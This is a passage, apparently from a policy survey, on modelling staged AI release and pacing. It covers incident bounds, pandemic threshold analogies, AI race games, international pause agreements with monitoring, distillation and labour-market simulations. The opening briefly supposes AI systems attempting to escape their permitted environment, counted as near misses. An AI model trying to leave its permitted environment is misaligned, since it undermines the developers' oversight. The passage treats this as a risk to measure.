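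Counting near misses can help more. Suppose the developer records every attempt by an AI system to leave its permitted environment, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. If there are no attempts in 30,000 uses, the upper bound for successful escapes is one in a million uses. This bound holds only if the one-in-100 success rate is correct and stays the same in wider use. Red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system fail, can also reveal dangers that ordinary users would almost never encounter, but it doesn't show how often those failures will happen.

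### Early users and late harms

The 3/n rule assumes that early users resemble later ones, but they usually don't, because developers choose them for their skill or good intentions. Suppose one in 1,000 members of the public wants to misuse a system, and a tenth of those people's uses cause harm. If everybody uses the system equally often, public release produces one incident per 10,000 uses, while a trial that screens out such people produces none, however long it lasts.

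Guerreiro and colleagues present Project Glasswing as a limited trial that produces information about risks before wider release. The trial may well reveal accidents and technical flaws. But its members were repairing software, so their experience is weak evidence of what attackers would do with the same AI model.

Repeated use by the same people also provides less information than the same number of independent uses. If 300 testers each use a system 100 times, each person may ask for similar things every time. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's uses, a standard correction for clustered samples reduces the 30,000 uses to about 2,750 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1 in 900. Missing reports also raise the bound. If testers report only a tenth of the incidents, the bound for 30,000 independent uses rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

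Other harms take time to appear. A student may lose a skill slowly, and a company may not discover for months that someone stole its data. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore let the harm in the first period differ from the harm in the long run, so that some uncertainty remains even after a successful trial.

Suppose incidents take six months on average to be discovered, with a constant chance of discovery each month. If testers spread 30,000 uses evenly over two months, only 15 percent of the incidents will be visible at the end, and the upper bound on the incident rate is about 1 in 1,500. Doubling the number of uses in those two months lowers the bound to about 1 in 3,000. Keeping to 30,000 uses but watching for another six months lowers it to about 1 in 6,900. If a harm takes at least six months to appear, it won't show up during a two-month stage, however many users there are.

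A gate needs both a minimum number of uses and a minimum time. The developer can reach the number of uses quickly by adding users, but this exposes more people to any harm that hasn't yet appeared.

### Reopening thresholds in the pandemic

Epidemiologists simulated this kind of rule in 2020, as governments were deciding when to close and reopen public life. In the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's (2020) simulation of Great Britain, social distancing and school and university closures began when the number of new intensive-care cases in a week rose above an "on" threshold, and ended when it fell below an "off" threshold. In one example, the thresholds were 100 and 50 cases, and the restrictions were in force about two thirds of the time.

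Using separate thresholds for imposing and lifting restrictions prevents constant switching when the number of cases hovers around a single limit. In a scenario in which each infected person initially infects 2.4 others, raising the "on" threshold from 60 to 400 weekly cases increases deaths over two years from 8,700 to 39,000, but reduces the share of time under restrictions only from 78 to 71 percent. The "off" threshold is a quarter of the "on" threshold in both cases, so an outbreak takes about as long to grow and shrink at the higher level as at the lower one.

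Reopening sooner didn't help either. When the team raised the "off" threshold from a quarter to three quarters of the 400 cases, deaths rose from 39,000 to 51,000, while the share of time under restrictions stayed about the same. Each closure was shorter, but the next one came sooner.

In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) describe a system with more steps, which Austin, Texas, had used since May 2020. Its four stages ranged from recommended precautions to a stay-at-home order. The three stricter stages began when the seven-day average of daily hospital admissions passed 10, 20 and 120, and each stage lasted at least 14 days. They chose these thresholds to minimise the cost of restrictions while keeping a 95 percent chance that intensive care would not run out of beds.

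They then ran 300 simulations of the following year for each of several rules:

| Rule | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance of too few intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages, hospital admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
| Two stages, hospital admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| French rule, share of intensive-care beds in use | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard rule, new cases | 42 | 0% |

Intermediate stages reduced the time under the strictest restrictions from 65 to 14 days. The French rule did worse than the Austin rule on both measures, because intensive-care beds fill late, when many more patients will soon need them. The comparison somewhat favours the Austin rule, since Yang and colleagues chose its thresholds in the same simulation they used to judge it.

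The other possible signals were also delayed. Deaths came about three weeks after infection and took more time to report, while case counts depended on how many people could get a test and how quickly laboratories returned results. Even after a prompt decision, restrictions took time to work. In the British simulation that applied all of them, demand for intensive care kept rising for about three weeks after they began.

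A modeller can include the same problem in an AI gate. Suppose use doubles every month and incident reports arrive two months late. When the reports show 10 incidents a month, the real number is already 40. To act when the real number reaches 10, the regulator would have to set the threshold at 2.5 reported incidents a month.

The analogy with AI fails in several ways. Hospital admissions were frequent, and every hospital could count them in much the same way, so the threshold could give a warning before the disaster. With AI, there may be no serious sign before the catastrophe itself. Yang and colleagues could also fit their model to more than seven months of hospital records, though this alone doesn't make its projections accurate.

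People can respond to an AI gate in ways that a virus can't. An attacker may behave well during the early stages and wait for full access, and a company may classify an incident as minor to avoid going back a stage. Closing may also be quicker, because a company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers much faster than a city can close its schools.

A city also reopens the same schools and restaurants it closed, whereas a laboratory may resume with a new AI model and compute that accumulated during the pause. Evidence from the old model may then no longer apply, so a cautiously designed gate would restart the count from zero. If the three stages took at least 11 months and a new model arrived every few months, no model would reach the last stage, and the gate would in effect become a permanent restriction.

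## Modelling rival developers and governments

A laboratory that pauses or waits at a release gate has to consider rivals that do neither. The pacing model represents these rivals only as a limit on how much of its lead the laboratory may use. Once rivals can respond, a rule that makes one developer safer may make the world more dangerous, and some rules work only if everyone follows them.

### Copying the most successful developer

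*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates 100 developers who race in pairs to dominate a field of AI. A race takes W rounds at normal speed. Safe developers take precautions that slightly reduce their payoff each round. Unsafe developers skip the precautions and move s times as fast, for instance 1.5 times. Whoever is ahead in a round earns a small benefit, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize, with ties shared equally. An unsafe developer has probability p of losing all its winnings in a disaster, or half that probability if it is unsafe only half the time. It also earns nothing for any round in which a regulator catches it.

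Some simulated developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their opponent's choice from the previous round. Developers compare their earnings and tend to switch to the strategy that earns more, though they sometimes make mistakes or try something at random.

In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers share it sooner than two safe ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Per round, they earn s(1 − p) times as much as two safe developers would. The developers are therefore better off if everybody is safe when

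p > 1 − 1/s

But safety may not spread even then, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Suppose half of all opponents are safe and half unsafe. A safe developer wins a quarter of the prizes on average, and an unsafe one wins three quarters. Copying favours safety only if the disasters cancel out both this threefold advantage and the extra speed:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, which gives three regions:

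| Probability of disaster | Best for the developers together | What copying leads to | Effect of making everybody safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development | None |
| 33% to 78% | Safe development | Unsafe development | Average earnings rise |
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development | Average earnings fall |

Blanket sanctions can reduce welfare when the risk of disaster is low. If the probability of disaster is 60 percent, making every developer act safely raises average earnings by two thirds. If it is 10 percent, the same rule lowers them by about a quarter, because developers give up speed to avoid a fairly small risk. In long races, where the prize is far away, developers may even be more cautious than is good for them.

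Welfare here means the developers' average earnings. Han and colleagues find the same regions when a disaster also harms the other developers. To account for the public, a modeller would have to add its losses, which would shrink the region where unsafe development is beneficial.

### People in the same race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people into a similar race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company that chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with an expected length of nine, and the company further ahead at the end won 100 points.

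A company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of the company's choices that were unsafe, and reached 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if all of them were.

Players did not choose more safely with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that they would. A separate test of the players' attitudes to risk also failed to predict their choices.

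The rules of the game may explain the first result, because a player needs to be only half a step ahead to win. In a nine-round race against an opponent who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the prize with a setback risk of 7 percent in one group and 10 percent in the other. Expected earnings are about 103 and 99 points, compared with 59 if both players are always safe. The higher maximum risk therefore hardly weakens the incentive to make an unsafe choice.

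Fernández Domingos and Han later added the group with a maximum of 10 percent, which behaved differently from the other two. Their regressions point to more unsafe choices in this group, as one would expect, but a figure caption gives the opposite direction.

The other findings come from unplanned analyses. The clearest is that players responded to each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. The effect was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in the planned analysis, which accounts for each pair's general tendency to be unsafe.

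The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just made safe choices, the one further behind was more likely to make an unsafe choice next, but this effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates suggest that those ahead were more likely to make another. A modeller could reasonably make simulated developers respond to a rival's last move, but should test several assumptions about how they respond to being behind.

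The researchers then compared the players with a simulated population that learns by copying. They added a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. A simulated player with strategy B switches to strategy A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_A − f_B)))

where f_A and f_B are the expected earnings from each strategy, and β measures how strongly players respond to the difference.

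With β at 2, a player almost always switches for an extra 10 points. The most common strategy is then always unsafe at 10 percent risk, starting unsafe and copying at 60 percent, and starting safe and copying at 90 percent. The real players showed no such difference between 60 and 90 percent. The best fit has β at 0.01, which makes the chance of switching for an extra 10 points 52 percent. This version reproduces the broad pattern across the three groups, but mainly because the simulated players act almost at random. Fernández Domingos and Han also chose the strategies after seeing the data, so the fit is weak evidence that people learn this way.

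### Laboratories that share one danger

The players in the experiment risked only their own earnings. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories, and a catastrophe at any one destroys the value of all three. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of compute for capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent. Their businesses are equally valuable, and one laboratory also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as one of those businesses.

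A laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win the prize. If T_n is the month in which laboratory n finishes, its chance is

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / Σ e^(−κT_m)

with the sum running over all the laboratories. Gan sets κ at 0.075, which means that a laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third.

Suppose a laboratory considers finishing a month later. Let V be the reduction in cumulative hazard if every laboratory did so. With N laboratories, one that slows down alone removes only V/N. It also waits longer for its money, at a discount rate r of 0.25 percent a month, and loses some of its chance of the prize. Delay is worthwhile for it only if

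V ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, here one half. The right-hand side is 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, all the laboratories slow down together, so none of them loses ground in the contest and they gain the whole of V. They should then accept a further month of delay whenever V is at least r, or 0.25 percent.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
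|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each counts the full hazard of its own research, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

Gan chose κ to make the race match the assumed full-speed path, so the model doesn't predict the first row. The model instead gives a possible reason why laboratories would race that fast.

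The laboratories' excess speed has two causes, the contest between them and their neglect of the danger to others. The share due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction achieved by the common rule. If the laboratories already count the full hazard of their own research, removing the contest accounts for only the last 39 percent of that reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, and neglect of the danger to others becomes the larger cause.

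A voluntary promise by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three laboratories cuts capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as under the common rule.

Safety requirements also lose some of their effect if nothing limits the speed of development. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan doesn't model the audits, but tests what would happen if all the laboratories raised safety research to 25 percent of compute. They respond by raising capability research to 75 percent, which leaves no compute for customers, and the probability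 of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 percent.

In this model, publishing every capability finding immediately would work as well as the common rule, because no laboratory could get ahead and each would bear the full danger its research created. But real laboratories would keep some findings private or publish them late, and published findings would also reach foreign rivals.

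The number of laboratories also affects the risk. Two simulated laboratories put 11 percent of compute into capability research and have a 53 percent probability of catastrophe, while four put in 95 percent and have an 81 percent probability. A government that broke up a large laboratory to increase competition might therefore make the race more dangerous.

The common rule's 69 months is a poor guide to the best speed for society, because the calculation counts only what the laboratories could gain or lose. Customers would wait more than four extra years for the strongest systems. A foreign rival would also overtake the laboratories after about 14 months.

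### Catching a leader that has stopped

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds that foreign rival to the pacing model. The following country's capability, F_B, grows at the rate

dF_B/dt = own research + δ · (F − F_B)

where F is the leading country's capability and δ is the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each month by copying. The more there is to copy, the faster it advances.

If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

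T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where u is the ratio of copying to own research when the leader stops. Suppose the follower is six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from copying. It closes about 70 percent of the gap in the first six months. By then there is much less left to copy, so it needs another six months for the rest.

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time to calculate how much of the follower's progress must come from copying. In the full model, where research accelerates, the share is 81 percent at the start. This share is sensitive to the size of the lead. In the simpler version, a four-month lead implies 94 percent and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent.

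The follower's own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability. The leader can therefore slow down a great deal and still stay ahead, as long as it keeps about 0.9 percent of its compute in capability research. The laboratories' common rule would leave only 0.06 percent, so the follower overtakes them.

### Domestic rules with a foreign rival

A leader that slows down without being overtaken may still increase the danger. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower races at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The next table compares some of the earlier rules with and without this rival:

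| Rule in the leading country | Leader alone | With follower, danger ends when one country finishes | With follower, danger ends when both finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 20% | 29% | 94% |
| Safety floor | 46% | 57% | 99% |
| Lag on research models | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on hazard | 65% | 97% | 99% |

The percentages are probabilities of catastrophe. The ceiling and the lag lower the leader's risk, but in the middle column they raise the global risk above that of an unrestricted race. Both slow the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, so the follower nearly catches up and two countries operate highly dangerous systems instead of one. Under the ceiling, the follower accounts for 47 percentage points of the global probability, compared with 13 in the unrestricted race.

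Compute floors spread the delay more evenly. With 5 percent of compute in capability research and 25 percent in safety research, the global probability is 41 percent.

The middle column covers the case where the first country to finish can make the other's AI harmless. If both countries must finish before the danger ends, the ceiling is about as bad as full speed and the lag is slightly better. The choice of rule then matters less than the follower's safety research. Under the pause, the probability of catastrophe is 94 percent in that case. It falls to 62 percent if the follower learns as fast as the leader usually does, and to 47 percent if the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of what the leader learns. A government that doubts that the first country can protect everybody may therefore do more good by sharing its safety research than by perfecting its domestic rules.

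### How long an agreement can last

If both countries pause for 12 months, the probability of catastrophe is 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. The advantage of an agreement is that the pause can last longer without either country being overtaken. With a 24-month pause by both, the probability is 7 percent if the danger ends when one country finishes, but 79 percent if both must finish.

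But each country would gain by cheating. Gan gives the outcomes these invented values, with the leader's first in each pair:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a race. Without monitoring, however, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

Suppose inspectors discover a secret programme at a rate of m times a month. If they find it within w months, the other country restarts its own programme in time and both get 1. Otherwise the cheater gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

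3.2 · e^(−mw) + 1 · (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

which requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can't exceed 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

The time available to respond, w, shrinks even if both countries obey the pause. The gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep acquiring compute. A follower that starts cheating later therefore has the same capability but more compute, so its research goes faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. After month 18.9, it would need less than 6.9 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

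The agreement lasts longer if both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it. This makes the mutual pause safer and raises its value from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes relatively less attractive, and the countries will pay more for monitoring. A response time of 5.4 months is then enough, which moves the limit to month 25.5.

Halving the cost of monitoring moves this point to month 31.8, but cooperation doesn't necessarily fail then. The example assumes a 36-month pause, so from then on the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up, and the game no longer applies.

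If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the limit on how long cooperation is supportable comes earlier, at month 10.9. Needing two months to restart has the same effect. A ban on making new training chips, such as the hardwired pause that Fithian and Holliday propose, should make the limit come later, because a cheater's research would no longer speed up with time.

Even an agreement that both governments have reason to keep offers limited protection. Monitoring that is just strong enough to deter a government still fails to detect 68 percent of secret programmes in time. It deters by making a secret programme too risky to be worthwhile, so it may fail against a government that values winning more than the model assumes. A race also remains an equilibrium, since neither country wants to pause if it expects the other to advance.

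The dates also depend on how dangerous the governments think a race would be. The probability of catastrophe in a race is 40 percent in the game but 80 percent in the physical scenario. At 80 percent, a country that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, so cooperation is supportable only from then until month 10.4. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, cooperation is worth less, and the agreement is supportable only for the first few days.

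A follower that cheats may still lose the race. In the example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and finishes first, in month 39.6. The follower gains from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it can use the lead against its rival.

### Oversight comes first

In Gan's model, countries can buy monitoring as soon as they agree to pause. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* examines whether countries would be able to show an inspector anything. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the first stage of the paper's game model, each of two rival states decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. In the second stage, which lasts until AGI arrives, the states repeatedly choose whether to comply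 with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret.

A state that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is complying. Restraint therefore depends on each state first overseeing its own companies, for example by registering compute, licensing developers and auditing data centres. The state that finds this oversight more burdensome determines whether restraint is possible, so it could be worthwhile to help a rival build its oversight. A state may also decide against oversight because it doubts that the other will build its own, and both can then race even though they would prefer an agreement.

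In both Gan's and RAND's games, there is less time to deal with a cheater later on, but for different reasons. In Gan's, extra compute lets the cheater catch up sooner. In RAND's, states come to believe that AGI is close, which leaves little time to punish anyone before it arrives. A ban on new chips would help with the extra compute but wouldn't reassure a state that already thinks AGI is imminent. RAND suggests tying what each state receives after AGI to how it behaved before, although someone would have to create and enforce this arrangement in advance.

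RAND finds that fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, because the cheater shares the danger it creates, but deterring states that mainly want to arrive first still requires detection. In Gan's game, too much fear can prevent the other country from responding. A simulation should include both effects, since a government frightened enough not to cheat may also be too frightened to restart when its rival does.

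### What the follower can copy

So far, the follower has copied the leader's latest work, including unreleased models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, argues that much of the copying depends on released models. Chinese companies train models on the answers of American ones (distillation) and follow techniques that American laboratories have already shown to work. They can also wait until training data becomes cheaper.

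According to ChinaTalk, Chinese AI is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation. The larger figure draws on an estimate by IFP, which assumes that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. IFP calculates that this advantage alone should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets the Chinese ones close half of that gap.

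ChinaTalk therefore expects longer delays before release would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. If American companies hold each new model for another six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from. Meanwhile, the American companies can keep developing AI at the same speed, so a release delay doesn't reduce the danger inside their laboratories.

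Gan's equation can represent this if the follower copies F(t − d), the leader's capability d months ago, instead of F(t). At constant speeds, the follower eventually trails the leader by

(1 − a/v) / δ + d

months, where v is the leader's speed and a is the speed of the follower's own research. Each month of release delay eventually adds a month to the lead. If the lead is six months at first, a six-month delay raises it to 12. If half of the copying comes from theft, gossip and other routes that don't depend on release, the lead rises only to nine.

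Judged by released models alone, the follower would at first seem to be catching up. While the leader releases nothing for six months, the follower closes about 70 percent of the gap to the leader's last released model and appears to be less than two months behind. But its distance from the leader's unreleased models grows from six months to nearly eight. Tang Jie, a founder of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes something similar in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, where he says the gap may be widening because American companies have many models they haven't released.

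A release delay would matter less if companies stopped distillation in other ways. Anthropic hides its models' full reasoning and says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk says users can still see much of what a model does when it writes and tests code, which makes programming skills easier to copy.

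Gan and ChinaTalk agree that the United States could slow down somewhat without being overtaken, because its rival relies on copying. ChinaTalk sees this as a reason the country might regulate AI without an agreement with China. But ChinaTalk judges success by whether the United States keeps its lead, while Gan judges it by the global probability of catastrophe. In Gan's model, the hazard ceiling preserves the lead but can still raise that probability.

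They also imply different speeds for the follower's own research. If Chinese laboratories have a sixteenth of the compute and devote the same share of it to capability research, their own research would be 25 percent as fast as the American laboratories' under Gan's square-root rule, almost twice the 13 percent in Gan's main example. The leader would then have to keep about 3 percent of its compute in capability research to avoid being overtaken, instead of 0.9 percent. Gan also tests a follower whose own research is 27 percent as fast as the leader's. That follower catches a halted leader in nine months instead of 12, and a mutual pause is supportable only to month 8.

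A model also needs a rule for when a government abandons a delay. Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the decision depends more on how threatening China seems than on measured capability. Some runs should therefore let the government respond to the gap between released models rather than the real gap. In the six-month example, the government might end the delay when its rival appears to be catching up, even though its real lead is growing.

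## Modelling firms, workers and households

Delaying an AI system also delays its effects on firms and workers. Some firms would have used it to replace workers, others would have hired more, and a few would have lost money when the system made mistakes. The pacing model counts only the value of services to customers, so it leaves out job losses and bankruptcies. To compare policies on these outcomes, a modeller has to add the people and organisations that use AI.

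### Who has to be in the model

| Agent | What it knows | What it decides | Data for its rule | How a release date or pause reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | Prices and track records of available AI systems; own costs and losses; what similar firms do | Which tasks to give to AI; whom to hire or dismiss | Surveys of AI use by industry and firm size; company accounts | Access opens on the firm's date; a training pause leaves it with today's systems |
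| Workers | Own skills and pay; the vacancies they find | Where to apply; what pay to accept; whether to retrain | Employment records; vacancy counts | Through employers' hiring; a delay gives time to retrain |
| Households | Income, savings, debts and prices | How much to spend | Spending surveys; studies of how people use windfalls | Through wages, benefits and prices |
| Insurers | Past claims; the client's industry and AI system | Premiums, exclusions and payout limits | Claims records, or those of cyber insurance where AI claims are scarce | A staged release produces some claims before most clients buy |
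| Regulators | Incident reports and job statistics, both late | When to open the next stage; whom to support | Past decisions; known reporting delays | They set the date or the test |

Workers and households are separate because a household may have two earners or none, and it also spends savings and benefits.

Firms can keep adopting available AI during a pause in training. MIT Media Lab's *The Labor Market has an Iceberg Problem* (2026) reports that visible AI adoption accounts for about 2.2 percent of the value of American wages, while the skills that AI already has account for 11.7 percent. The second figure measures exposure, not job losses, since a firm may never automate a task or may keep the worker for other tasks. But the gap suggests that jobs could keep changing throughout a long training pause. If the laboratory gave its freed compute to customers, as in one of Gan's two pauses,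 AI services might become cheaper and adoption might speed up.

Governments have begun to use agent-based models of whole economies for other policies. *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget* (Youngman, Lopes Alves and colleagues, 2026) describes one that researchers in Oxford are building with the British energy department. The model will estimate how a limit on emissions affects growth, employment, inflation and inequality. Much of the early work is finding suitable records of individual households for the starting population. A model of AI adoption needs such records too, because two households with the same income will respond very differently to a lost job if only one has savings.

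### One month in the economy

Suppose that in month 3 of a staged release, 1,000 businesses with 100 employees each get access to a new AI system. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Firms first decide whether to use the AI system. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), firms choose between AI and a worker for each task, and adoption follows a logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. In a staged release, each group of firms would have its own curve, starting on the date it gets access. Under a simple rule, a firm gives a task to AI if the system is good enough and the wages saved exceed the fee plus the expected cost of errors. Suppose 50 firms adopt the system this month and it can do a tenth of their work, the equivalent of 500 jobs.

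The businesses use some of the freed time to produce more. They also cut 300 positions by dismissing 150 people and leaving 150 vacancies unfilled. Layoff counts don't include the unfilled vacancies, but these leave another 150 people still looking for work.

If each job paid 3,000 a month, workers lose 900,000 in wages. Benefits replace half of this, and households cut their spending by 80 percent of the remaining loss, or 360,000. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) focuses on this fall in spending. Displaced workers are also customers, so their lost spending reduces every firm's revenue. A restaurant may therefore lose business in month 3 even if the staged release hasn't given it access to the AI system.

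Some of the 900,000 pays for the AI, and the rest becomes profit or lower prices. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tracks this money by recording every payment as a receipt for somebody else. A model that subtracts the lost wages but leaves out where the money went will exaggerate the fall in demand. Demand may still fall if the owners save most of their gains or the AI company is abroad.

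Finally, one of the 50 businesses loses its customer records to an AI error. Its insurer pays part of the cost and raises premiums. Other firms hear about it, and in month 4 only 4 percent of the businesses with access adopt the system, instead of 5 percent. The regulator gets the report in month 5.

### How much unemployment a slower release prevents

A small calculation helps to show which of these steps matter most. It is an illustration with assumed rates and not a forecast. Let d be the share of employed people whom AI displaces each month, and f the share of displaced people who find work each month. Unemployment from displacement, u, stops changing when as many people lose jobs as find them:

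d(1 − u) = f · u, so u = d / (d + f)

| | 20% of the displaced find work each month | 10% find work each month |
|---|---|---|
| AI displaces 1% of workers a month | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| AI displaces 0.5% of workers a month | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Halving displacement therefore does as much good as doubling the rate at which people find work. A government that can't slow down AI could in principle get the same result from retraining, if retraining doubled that rate.

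But a slower release may only spread job losses over more time, without reducing the number of people displaced. Suppose AI displaces 12 of every 100 workers in total, and 20 percent of those out of work find a job each month. Unemployment peaks at 4.7 percent if the displacement takes 12 months, and at 2.5 percent if it takes 24. Either way, each displaced worker is out of work for five months on average, for a total of 60 months of unemployment per 100 workers.

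The total changes if too many people are looking for work at once. If employers can hire at most 0.6 displaced workers a month for every 100 in the workforce, the fast release peaks at 6.2 percent and causes 81 months of unemployment, while the slow one still causes 60 because it never produces enough job-seekers to reach the limit. A modeller testing whether a staged release protects workers should therefore look closely at how job-finding depends on the number of people searching. Postponing the whole release by six months without slowing it helps only if somebody uses that time to prepare.

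The calculation leaves out ordinary unemployment, new jobs that AI creates, lower pay in the next job, people who give up looking, and the effect of lost wages on demand. It also treats all displaced workers alike, which can cause a large error. Suppose half of newly displaced workers have a 35 percent chance of finding work each month and the other half have a 5 percent chance. The average is still 20 percent, but steady-state unemployment at 1 percent displacement is 10.3 percent instead of 4.8 percent, because workers with the lower chance accumulate among the unemployed.

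### AI applicants in a simulated labour market

Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulates a labour market with 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside humans. People find vacancies slowly. AI applicants see every vacancy, apply to five firms per period, and never run out. A firm hires the cheapest adequate applicant, and prefers the human if the costs are equal. It replaces an employee with AI if

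12 · (w − c) > F

where w is the wage, c is the cost of the AI per period and F is the cost of dismissing somebody. If the wage is 1, the AI costs 0.7 and F is 2, the firm saves 3.6 over 12 periods and dismisses the worker. If the AI costs 0.9, it saves only 1.2 and doesn't.

Fofanah ran each version 30 times with AI and 30 times without, using the same random numbers in each pair:

| Version | Rise in unemployment when AI enters (percentage points) |
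|---|---|
| Main version: AI costs 70% of the wage | 4.1 |
| Sales respond less to lower prices | 7.2 |
| Sales respond much more to lower prices | 0.3 |
| AI costs as much as a worker | 9.2 |
| Firms can't add or cut positions | 23.7 |

In the main version, which has 300 people, AI reduces the number in work by 12.2. If dismissals are too expensive to be worthwhile, the reduction is only 5.0, all from firms using AI to fill vacancies that people would have filled. Protection against dismissal therefore saves jobs when AI is cheap, but has no effect when AI costs as much as a worker, because firms then dismiss nobody.

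In Fofanah's simulation, cheap AI displaces fewer people than expensive AI. When AI costs 70 percent of a worker's wage, firms expand from 250 positions to 312, and people get some of the new jobs. When it costs the full wage, firms expand only to 277, and AI still reaches most vacancies first. This doesn't show that a policy that makes AI more expensive would hurt workers, because the result depends on AI filling jobs even when it has no price advantage, and Fofanah doesn't test AI that costs more than a worker.

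The sizes of these effects are not estimates for a real economy. In the model, unemployment is around 32 percent after AI enters, so it must be about 28 percent without AI. Wages never change, and workers who lose their income don't buy less, so the demand effect in *The AI Layoff Trap* can't occur.

AI enters in period 40 of every run, so the simulation doesn't test release timing, but its results give a reason to do so. Unemployment rises by up to 9.1 percentage points just after AI enters. The effect shrinks to 2.9 points by the middle of the run, as firms expand and people find new jobs, and is 4.5 points at the end. Admitting AI applicants gradually, or to a few firms at a time, might avoid much of the early jump. Testing this would only require adding an entry date for each firm and a limit on the number of AI applicants.

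Wossnig focuses more on who owns the AI, using a model of households, firms, a government and the rest of the world to compare taxes and a basic income. Without intervention, the Gini coefficient for wealth, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one household owns everything, settles at about 0.63. Taxes on wealth lower it to about 0.15, while an income tax that pays for a basic income leaves it nearly unchanged. If a country imports its AI, fees worth about an eighth of output go abroad, and taxes on robots or computing raise little from them. Production in the model always stays at full capacity, so layoffs can't cause a recession here either.

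Wossnig doesn't vary when AI arrives. New Consensus' *CrashLab*, a simulator with a million households and 50,000 firms, includes a spiral in which layoffs reduce spending and lead to more layoffs, but the policies it lets users test are basic income, job guarantees and taxes. To study staged release, a modeller would have to add access dates to a model like these.

### Firms played by a language model

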